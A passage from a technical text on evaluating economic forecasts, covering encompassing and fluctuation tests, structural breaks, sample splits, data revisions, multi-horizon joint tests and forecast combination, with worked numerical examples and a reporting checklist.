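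If an observable variable marks the unusual episodes, a researcher can test for them directly. In *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* (2023), Florens Odendahl, Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan let the mean of a series such as d depend on whether an economic indicator is above or below a threshold. They estimate the threshold from the data and use critical values that allow for the search. In one application, the gap between long and short interest rates did not help predict share returns on average, but it did when output growth was low.

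The method needs enough observations in the rarer state. A sample of 120 quarters may contain only a dozen recession quarters in two or three clusters, and the errors within a cluster are correlated. The researcher also has to choose the indicator, and trying several until one works brings back the problem of false rejections.

### The fluctuation test

Often no indicator is available, and a researcher only suspects that a forecast helped in some years. A natural approach is to compute the test statistic in a window of m forecasts and move the window through the sample. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi turned this into a formal test in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2010). For squared-error differences or for d, the statistic at each date is

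F(t) = (sum of the m values in the window) / (ω̂ × √m),

where ω̂² is the long-run variance estimated from the whole sample. The null hypothesis is that the mean is zero at every date, and the test rejects if the largest F(t) exceeds a threshold.

That threshold must allow for the many chances to find a large value. When the window covers a third of the sample, the one-sided 5% threshold is about 2.7 instead of 1.64, which greatly reduces power. Suppose a forecast helps in only one 40-quarter stretch, where the expected t-statistic is 2.49. A researcher who knew the dates in advance would detect the improvement 80% of the time. The statistic for the same stretch exceeds 2.7 only about 42% of the time, although neighbouring windows slightly increase the test's chance of detecting the improvement. A shorter window can locate a brief advantage more precisely, but it contains fewer observations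 and raises the threshold further.

Rolling plots are also easy to misread without the test. D'Agostino and Whelan plot t-statistics from ten-year windows, and those for the staff's four-quarter inflation forecasts fall steadily from the early 1990s. Their 109 quarters contain 70 such windows, but at most two that don't overlap. Neighbouring windows share 39 of their 40 quarters, so even noise would produce a smooth rise and fall. An abrupt change would also look gradual, because the window takes ten years to pass over it.

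### How a break can hide a real difference

A change in the mean of d also affects the standard error. The HAC formula measures deviations from the mean of the whole sample. If d is high in one period and low in another, neighbouring deviations tend to have the same sign, which the formula counts as serial correlation. This raises the estimated variance and lowers the t-statistic.

In this example, d is uncorrelated and has a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is m in the first 40 quarters, and forecast 2 adds nothing in the remaining 80. The table gives approximate typical t-statistics for the full 120 quarters, using a short bandwidth of 5 and the longer bandwidth of 15 given by the 1.3√T rule.

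| Mean of d in the first 40 quarters | t with the true variance | t with M = 5 | t with M = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.19 | 1.86 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 3.65 | 2.54 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 7.30 | 3.19 | 2.07 |
| One-sided 5% threshold | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.92 |

With the longer bandwidth, the typical t-statistic stays at or below about 2.2, no matter how much forecast 2 helps in the first period. A test on the first 40 quarters alone would have an expected t-statistic of 3.8 even in the first row. A researcher could therefore find that forecast 2 clearly contributes in one decade but find no contribution over the thirty years that include it.

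Luis Martins and Pierre Perron showed in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (2016) that the fluctuation test can have a related problem, in that its power can be low and may not rise as the difference between the forecasts grows. They recommend standard tests for a change in the mean of the loss differences, which search over possible break dates. Alessandro Casini, Taosong Deng and Perron derived the general effect of such changes on variance estimates and found that long-bandwidth and fixed-smoothing tests are affected more than short-bandwidth ones. They recommend estimators that also smooth over time, to avoid mixing distant periods. So although long bandwidths prevent false rejections in a stable sample, they are the most likely to hide a difference between forecasts when the sample is unstable.

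Tests for a change have low power too. With 120 one-quarter forecasts, σΔ equal to σc and a mid-sample break at an unknown date, λ would have to change by about 0.7 for 80% power. At four quarters, with the smaller forecast difference and the overlap used in the earlier power example, it would have to change by about 2.2, far outside the usual range of weights. A test for a change also cannot detect a contribution that is the same throughout the sample, so it does not replace the ordinary encompassing test.

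### Choosing the window or the split

Researchers who fit their own models must also choose where to split the sample between estimation and evaluation. A later split gives more accurate coefficients, while an earlier one gives more forecasts and so more information about accuracy, as Clark and McCracken (2011) explain in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, an earlier version of their handbook chapter. The literature offers little guidance on the best choice. Moving the split also changes the true weight, because λ depends on R when the coefficients are estimated.

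Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list studies, mostly of exchange rates, that used estimation windows of 42 to 216 observations and usually reported results for only one size. A researcher who tries many sizes and reports the best result will reject a true null too often. One who tries only a single size may miss predictive ability that another would reveal.

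Suppose a researcher with 120 uncorrelated forecast comparisons tests the last 40, the last 80 and all 120, and reports a finding if any of the three tests is significant at the two-sided 5% level. The chance of a false finding is 10.7%. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.29 for all three tests brings it back to 5%. If the researcher instead tests three separate decades of 40 comparisons each, the chance of at least one false rejection is 14%.

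Inoue and Rossi's remedy is to compute the test for every window size in a wide range, by default from 15% to 85% of the sample. They then compare either the largest or the average statistic with thresholds derived for that purpose. When they applied this to exchange rate models, they found much stronger evidence that the models could forecast than the earlier studies had. They suggest that frequent changes in the relations between exchange rates and their predictors may favour short windows.

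Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann studied the same problem in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (2012). They found that searching over splits is most likely to produce spurious rejections when the split is late, which leaves a short evaluation period, while the test has the most power when the split is early. A significant result from a late split therefore deserves the most suspicion. They propose a test based on the smallest p-value across splits, with critical values that allow for the search.

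Both methods test whether a model forecasts well for some window, but neither shows when it did so. Searching over windows also raises the threshold for significance, which reduces power against an advantage that a test at one well-chosen split would have detected. Inoue and Rossi's version for large windows assumes stationary data, which rules out structural breaks.

### Revised outcome data

Statistical agencies revise output and inflation figures for years after they first publish them. If v is the revision, the error of forecast 1 changes from e1 to e1 + v, and the numerator of λ from E[e1Δ] to E[e1Δ] + E[vΔ]. A revision that neither forecaster could have predicted is uncorrelated with Δ, so it leaves λ unchanged, but it makes the errors larger, which lowers the test's power. If the revision is correlated with the difference between the forecasts, λ depends on which figures the researcher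 uses.

Shin and Schor reproduce an example by Tom Stark (2010) that covers survey forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2007. Measured against the first published figures, the survey's current-quarter forecasts had a root mean squared error of 1.40, which was 0.81 times that of an autoregression (p = 0.02). Measured against the figures published one quarter later, the error was 1.69 and the ratio 0.88 (p = 0.07), so changing only the outcome data made the result no longer significant at the 5% level.

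Most of this change is consistent with unpredictable revisions. The survey's mean squared error rose by 0.90, from 1.96 to 2.86. Adding the same amount to the autoregression's mean squared error would raise the ratio of root mean squared errors from 0.81 to 0.85, about two thirds of the way to the reported 0.88.

The choice of data release could still favour one side in the Federal Reserve dispute. Guisinger and colleagues, who use the second revision, note that private forecasters may aim at the first release, while the staff may care more about the final value. D'Agostino and Whelan use figures published about two quarters after the first release. Chudik and Martínez García forecast consumer prices, which the statistical agency revises very little. Their comparison therefore differs from the earlier ones in both inflation measure and period, and either difference could explain the change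 in the staff's weight.

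## Comparing results across horizons and samples

Suppose a study estimates the weight on forecast 2 as 0.45 one quarter ahead and 0.25 four quarters ahead, each with a standard error of 0.20. The t-statistics are 2.25 and 1.25, so the test rejects encompassing at one quarter but not at four. To learn whether the weights differ, the researcher has to test the difference of 0.20 between them. If the two estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28 and a t-statistic of 0.71. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.20 and the t-statistic rises to 1.0. Neither t-statistic is close to significant.

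Gelman and Stern (2006) made the general point in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. It also applies when the p-values are not close to the threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, Gelman (2019) compares two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most readers would call a failure and a clear success. The estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so the difference between them is only 1.1 times its own standard error.

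Weights estimated over several periods can seem to follow a trend when their differences may be due to chance. If a forecast's weights in three decades are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.20, the forecast seems to lose its value steadily. To test whether the three weights are equal, the researcher divides each weight's distance from the average of 0.25 by the standard error, squares the results and adds them up. The total is 2.0. If the true weights were equal, chance would produce a total at least that large 37% of the time.

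The estimate for one decade should also be compared with estimates for the other decades rather than with the full-sample estimate. The decade supplies a third of the full sample's data, so treating the two estimates as independent gives the wrong standard error for their difference.

### Testing whether two weights are equal

Estimates from separate decades are nearly independent, but estimates at two horizons in the same decade are correlated because a recession affects the errors at both. Comparing the two horizons therefore requires the covariance between their estimates. One way to get it is to stack the two error regressions in a single dataset, with a separate λ for each horizon, and compute a HAC covariance matrix for both slopes together.

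A shortcut gives the same answer for the difference. For each forecast date t and horizon h, compute

c(t,h) = Δ(t,h) × ec(t,h) / (average of Δ² at horizon h),

where ec is the regression residual. The sampling error of the estimated λ(h) is approximately the average of c(t,h) over the dates, with the true errors in place of the residuals. The HAC standard error of the series c(t,h1) − c(t,h2) is therefore the standard error of the difference between the two weights. This method needs only one long-run variance, and it automatically includes the correlation between horizons.

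That correlation can be high. Suppose growth is pure noise around its average and the forecasters disagree in the same pattern at both horizons. The weights for one-quarter growth and for total growth over four quarters then have a correlation of 0.5 if Δ is serially uncorrelated, 0.65 if its persistence is 0.5 and 0.92 if its persistence is 0.9. Correlating c(t,1) with c(t,4) date by date would give 0.5 in every case, because it would miss the shocks that a one-quarter error shares with the errors of four-quarter forecasts made up to three quarters earlier.

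The researcher can instead estimate the standard error of the difference by resampling. The researcher arranges the errors and forecast differences at every horizon with one row per date, then draws blocks of consecutive rows at random until the artificial sample is as long as the real one. Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between horizons. The researcher computes the two weights and their difference in each artificial sample, and the standard deviation of that difference over, say, 999 samples is its standard error.

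Neither method works well with 40 quarters. Block resampling implies nearly the same variance as a Bartlett estimate whose bandwidth equals the block length, so it is also biased when blocks are short and noisy when they are long. A full covariance matrix is even harder to estimate because two forecasts at four horizons produce eight errors per date, and their covariance matrix has 36 distinct elements. Hendry and Martinez (2017), in *Evaluating multi-step system forecasts with relatively few forecast-error observations*, developed an estimator of this matrix for small samples.

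Low power is the larger problem. In the earlier example of 40 quarters, the standard error of λ was 0.16 at a one-quarter horizon and 0.49 at four quarters. Even with a correlation of 0.92 between the two estimates, their difference has a standard error of 0.35. A two-sided test would therefore have 80% power only if the true weights differed by about 1, which is the gap between forecast 1 encompassing forecast 2 and the reverse.

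The two regressions must also have the same form. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, describes a reanalysis of Bates and Granger's original example, which combined two trend forecasts of an output index for 1950 to 1965. The best weight on the linear trend was 0.16, but removing each forecast's past average error changed it to −0.22. A researcher who includes an intercept at one horizon and omits it at another could therefore cause the weight to change sign. With 16 observations, though, both weights are only about one standard error from zero.

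### How the sample changes with the horizon

A longer horizon leaves fewer observations. Suppose two institutions publish forecasts in every quarter from 1 to 40, and outcomes are known up to quarter 40. A researcher can use every available forecast, match the horizons by origin (the quarter when the forecast was made), or match them by target (the quarter being forecast). The table shows the number of forecasts and the target quarters they cover.

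| Rule | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every available forecast | 39 (quarters 2–40) | 36 (quarters 5–40) | 32 (quarters 9–40) |
| Same origins, quarters 1–32 | 32 (quarters 2–33) | 32 (quarters 5–36) | 32 (quarters 9–40) |
| Same targets, quarters 9–40 | 32 (quarters 9–40) | 32 (quarters 9–40) | 32 (quarters 9–40) |

Matching by origin gives equal sample sizes, which can hide that the outcomes differ. In the earlier example, λ is 0.8 in recessions and zero otherwise, and the forecast difference is four times as large in recessions. If this holds at every horizon, the horizon itself has no influence on λ.

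| Recession | Rule | λ at h = 1 | λ at h = 4 | λ at h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters 3–6 | Every available forecast | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Quarters 3–6 | Same origins | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Quarters 3–6 | Same targets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarters 34–37 | Every available forecast | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Quarters 34–37 | Same origins | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Quarters 34–37 | Same targets | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

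When the recession comes early in the sample, forecast 2 seems to add less information as the horizon grows. When it comes late and forecast origins are matched across horizons, forecast 2 seems to add information only at long horizons. Matching by target quarter removes both misleading patterns, but with the early recession it also discards the only quarters in which forecast 2 was useful.

Matching by origin is better when the change comes from the forecasters. If one institution adopts a new model in quarter 20, matching by target puts 20 of the 32 one-quarter-ahead forecasts after the change but only 13 of the eight-quarter-ahead forecasts. Careful researchers therefore run both versions, and a result that holds in only one probably depends on a few quarters at either end of the sample.

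### Fifteen tests at once

Testing five horizons in each of three decades gives 15 tests. If forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 in all of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. Test statistics for different horizons within a decade are usually positively correlated, which lowers that chance. The table assumes normally distributed statistics, one-sided tests and independent decades.

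| Correlation between any two horizons in a decade | Chance of at least one false rejection | Average number of false rejections when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 14% | 5.3 |

The expected number of false rejections is 0.75 in every row. Correlation makes false rejections more likely to occur together, so significant results at three horizons in the same decade are much weaker evidence than significant results in three separate decades.

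The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 15 tests, the one-sided threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.71, and the power of a test that had 60% power drops to 21%. Fosten and Gutknecht warn in *Horizon confidence sets* that testing each horizon separately may produce too many false positives, but that Bonferroni-type corrections become too conservative when there are many horizons.

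### One test for all horizons

A researcher who wants to compare forecasts across all horizons together can replace the separate tests with one joint test. Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, illustrates the need for this with monthly forecasts of the earnings of US production workers, made by two methods at horizons of 2 to 24 months. Only six of the 23 Diebold–Mariano statistics were significant. Most of the other 17 had the same sign as the significant ones, but six had the opposite sign.

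Quaedvlieg proposed two definitions of overall superiority. Under average superiority, a forecast has the smaller weighted average of expected losses across horizons, so good performance at one horizon can offset poor performance at another. The test applies the Diebold–Mariano statistic to the averaged loss differences. Under uniform superiority, a forecast has the smaller expected loss at every horizon, and the test statistic is the smallest of the separate Diebold–Mariano statistics.

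Quaedvlieg took the threshold for the uniform test from a block bootstrap that assumed equal accuracy at every horizon. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, showed that this threshold is too low. The null hypothesis is that the forecast is no better at one or more horizons, even if it is far better at all the others. If there are five independent horizons and the forecasts are equally accurate at each, the smallest statistic exceeds −0.12 only 5% of the time, so the bootstrap threshold is about −0.12. If one forecast is instead much better at four horizons and equal at the fifth, the smallest statistic almost always comes from the fifth horizon, where it exceeds −0.12 in 55% of samples.

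The correct threshold is the ordinary 1.64. The corrected test (Monschang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a significant result at every horizon. It has little power when there are many horizons. With 80% power at each of five independent horizons, all five results are significant only 33% of the time. Monschang and colleagues also judged Quaedvlieg's empirical findings of uniform superiority statistically invalid, but their criticism does not affect the average test.

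For encompassing too, the researcher decides which claim to test and then chooses the statistic. The thresholds below are for five independent horizons in a large sample.

| Claim about forecast 2 | Statistic | One-sided 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adds information at one horizon or more | Largest t-statistic for d | 2.32 |
| Adds information on average | t-statistic for d averaged over the horizons | 1.64 |
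| Adds information at every horizon | Smallest t-statistic for d | 1.64 |

For the averaged test, dividing d at each horizon by its standard deviation stops the longest horizons, where squared errors are largest, from dominating the average. The threshold of 2.32 falls towards 1.64 as the correlation between horizons rises. A block bootstrap can estimate this threshold, and here it is correct to assume that d averages zero at every horizon, because that is the null hypothesis.

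Testing more horizons together doesn't always make a difference in accuracy easier to detect. In one of Quaedvlieg's simulations, the loss difference stayed the same across horizons while its variance grew, and the uniform test over 20 horizons rejected less than half as often as a test at the one-period horizon. The simulated samples had 250 to 1,000 observations, so they are weak evidence of how the test performs with 40 quarters of data. The theory also excludes models re-estimated on an expanding window, which many macroeconomic studies use to produce forecasts.

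Hungnes (2018), in *Encompassing tests for evaluating multi-step system forecasts invariant to linear transformations*, tests all variables and horizons jointly, using Statistics Norway's quarterly forecasts. The results do not depend on whether forecasters report levels or growth rates, a choice that can otherwise change the conclusion.

### Choosing among several forecasts

Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Tests for multiple forecast encompassing*, extended the test to several rivals. The researcher regresses e1 on e1 − e2, e1 − e3 and so on, and uses an F statistic to test whether all the slopes are zero. In the population, forecast 1 encompasses the group exactly when it encompasses each rival separately. In a sample, the joint and separate tests can disagree because the F test pools the evidence from all the rivals in a single test.

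Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *Combining forecasts based on multiple encompassing tests in a macroeconomic core system*, use encompassing tests to choose which forecasts to combine. They run the F test with each model in turn as forecast 1, drop the models for which it rejects, and average the remaining forecasts with equal weights. If all the tests reject, or none does, they average the forecasts from all the models.

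Costantini, Gunter and Kunst (2014), in *Forecast combinations in a DSGE-VAR lab*, tested the rule on artificial quarterly data from a standard model of the euro-area economy blended with a vector autoregression. The forecaster did not know that model and used four simpler ones to predict output. The first used only past output, the second added inflation, the third added the interest rate instead, and the fourth added three factors summarising nine other series. The artificial series had 40 to 200 quarters, with 10,000 to 50,000 replications for each length.

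Each test used far fewer observations than the series contained, because only the last 25% of the series supplied forecast errors. A 40-quarter series left nine errors at one quarter ahead and six at four quarters ahead for estimating a regression with three slopes. A 200-quarter series left 49 and 46.

The rule's gain over a simple average depended on the horizon. One quarter ahead, the rule had no clear advantage for series of 60 to 120 quarters, and the average squared errors of all the methods were within 1% of one another. In small samples, the rule and the simple average gave the same forecast about 90% of the time because the tests seldom singled out a model. Three and four quarters ahead, the rule beat the simple average at every sample size. The gaps between methods were about 3% for series of 100 quarters, and the tests separated the models more often. An earlier version, *Forecast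 Combination Based on Multiple Encompassing Tests in a Macroeconomic DSGE System* (2010), suggested that 200 or more observations may be needed to establish a gain one quarter ahead.

A significance level of 1% gave the best forecasts almost everywhere, which suggests that dropping a useful model harms forecasts more than keeping a poor one. Weighting models by the inverse of their past mean squared errors, as Bates and Granger proposed, was better than equal weighting at a horizon of three quarters. The best method at most sample sizes was to use the tests to drop models and then apply the Bates-Granger weights to the rest.

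The gains disappeared on real US data from 1955 to 2013, where simple averages did best. One quarter ahead, no difference between the methods was significant at the 10% level. At longer horizons, the methods that kept every model were significantly better for estimation windows of 100 quarters and sometimes 120. Costantini and colleagues explain that dropping models helps when one model captures nearly all the useful information, as the factor model did in the large artificial samples. In the US data, the four models were about equally good, and each contributed some useful information.

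A later simulation study, *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, found that choosing models by accuracy tests brought some gains in small samples, but it found more evidence against the practice. Picking the model with the smallest past errors, without any test, did best in many cases. A test result is therefore a poor reason to discard a forecast, especially at one horizon while keeping it at another.

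### A procedure for analysts

1. Before computing any results, choose the target (a single quarter or a total), the data release, the regression, the horizons and the periods.
2. Put all horizons on the same target quarters, then repeat the analysis with the same origins.
3. Estimate λ at each horizon with a confidence interval. Use fixed-smoothing thresholds, or a bootstrap if the models are nested.
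4. Decide whether the claim concerns some horizon, the average or every horizon, and run the matching joint test.
5. Before describing a change, test the difference between the two weights directly, with its own standard error.
6. Check whether a few quarters produce the result. If the timing of a change is unknown, use a test that allows for the search over dates.
7. If the interval contains both zero and weights large enough to matter, report that the data cannot settle the question.

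A published table should then show, for each horizon and period:

- the number of forecasts, with the first and last target quarter;
- the estimated λ and its interval, including when the test does not reject;
- the mean squared error of each forecast and of the best combination;
- the test statistic, its threshold, the variance estimator and the bandwidth;
- the effective sample size, or the first few autocorrelations of d.

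A note below the table should give the number of horizons, periods and specifications the researchers tried, and the estimated differences between weights with their intervals. For the study at the start of this section, the difference would be 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.59, if the correlation between the estimates were 0.5.
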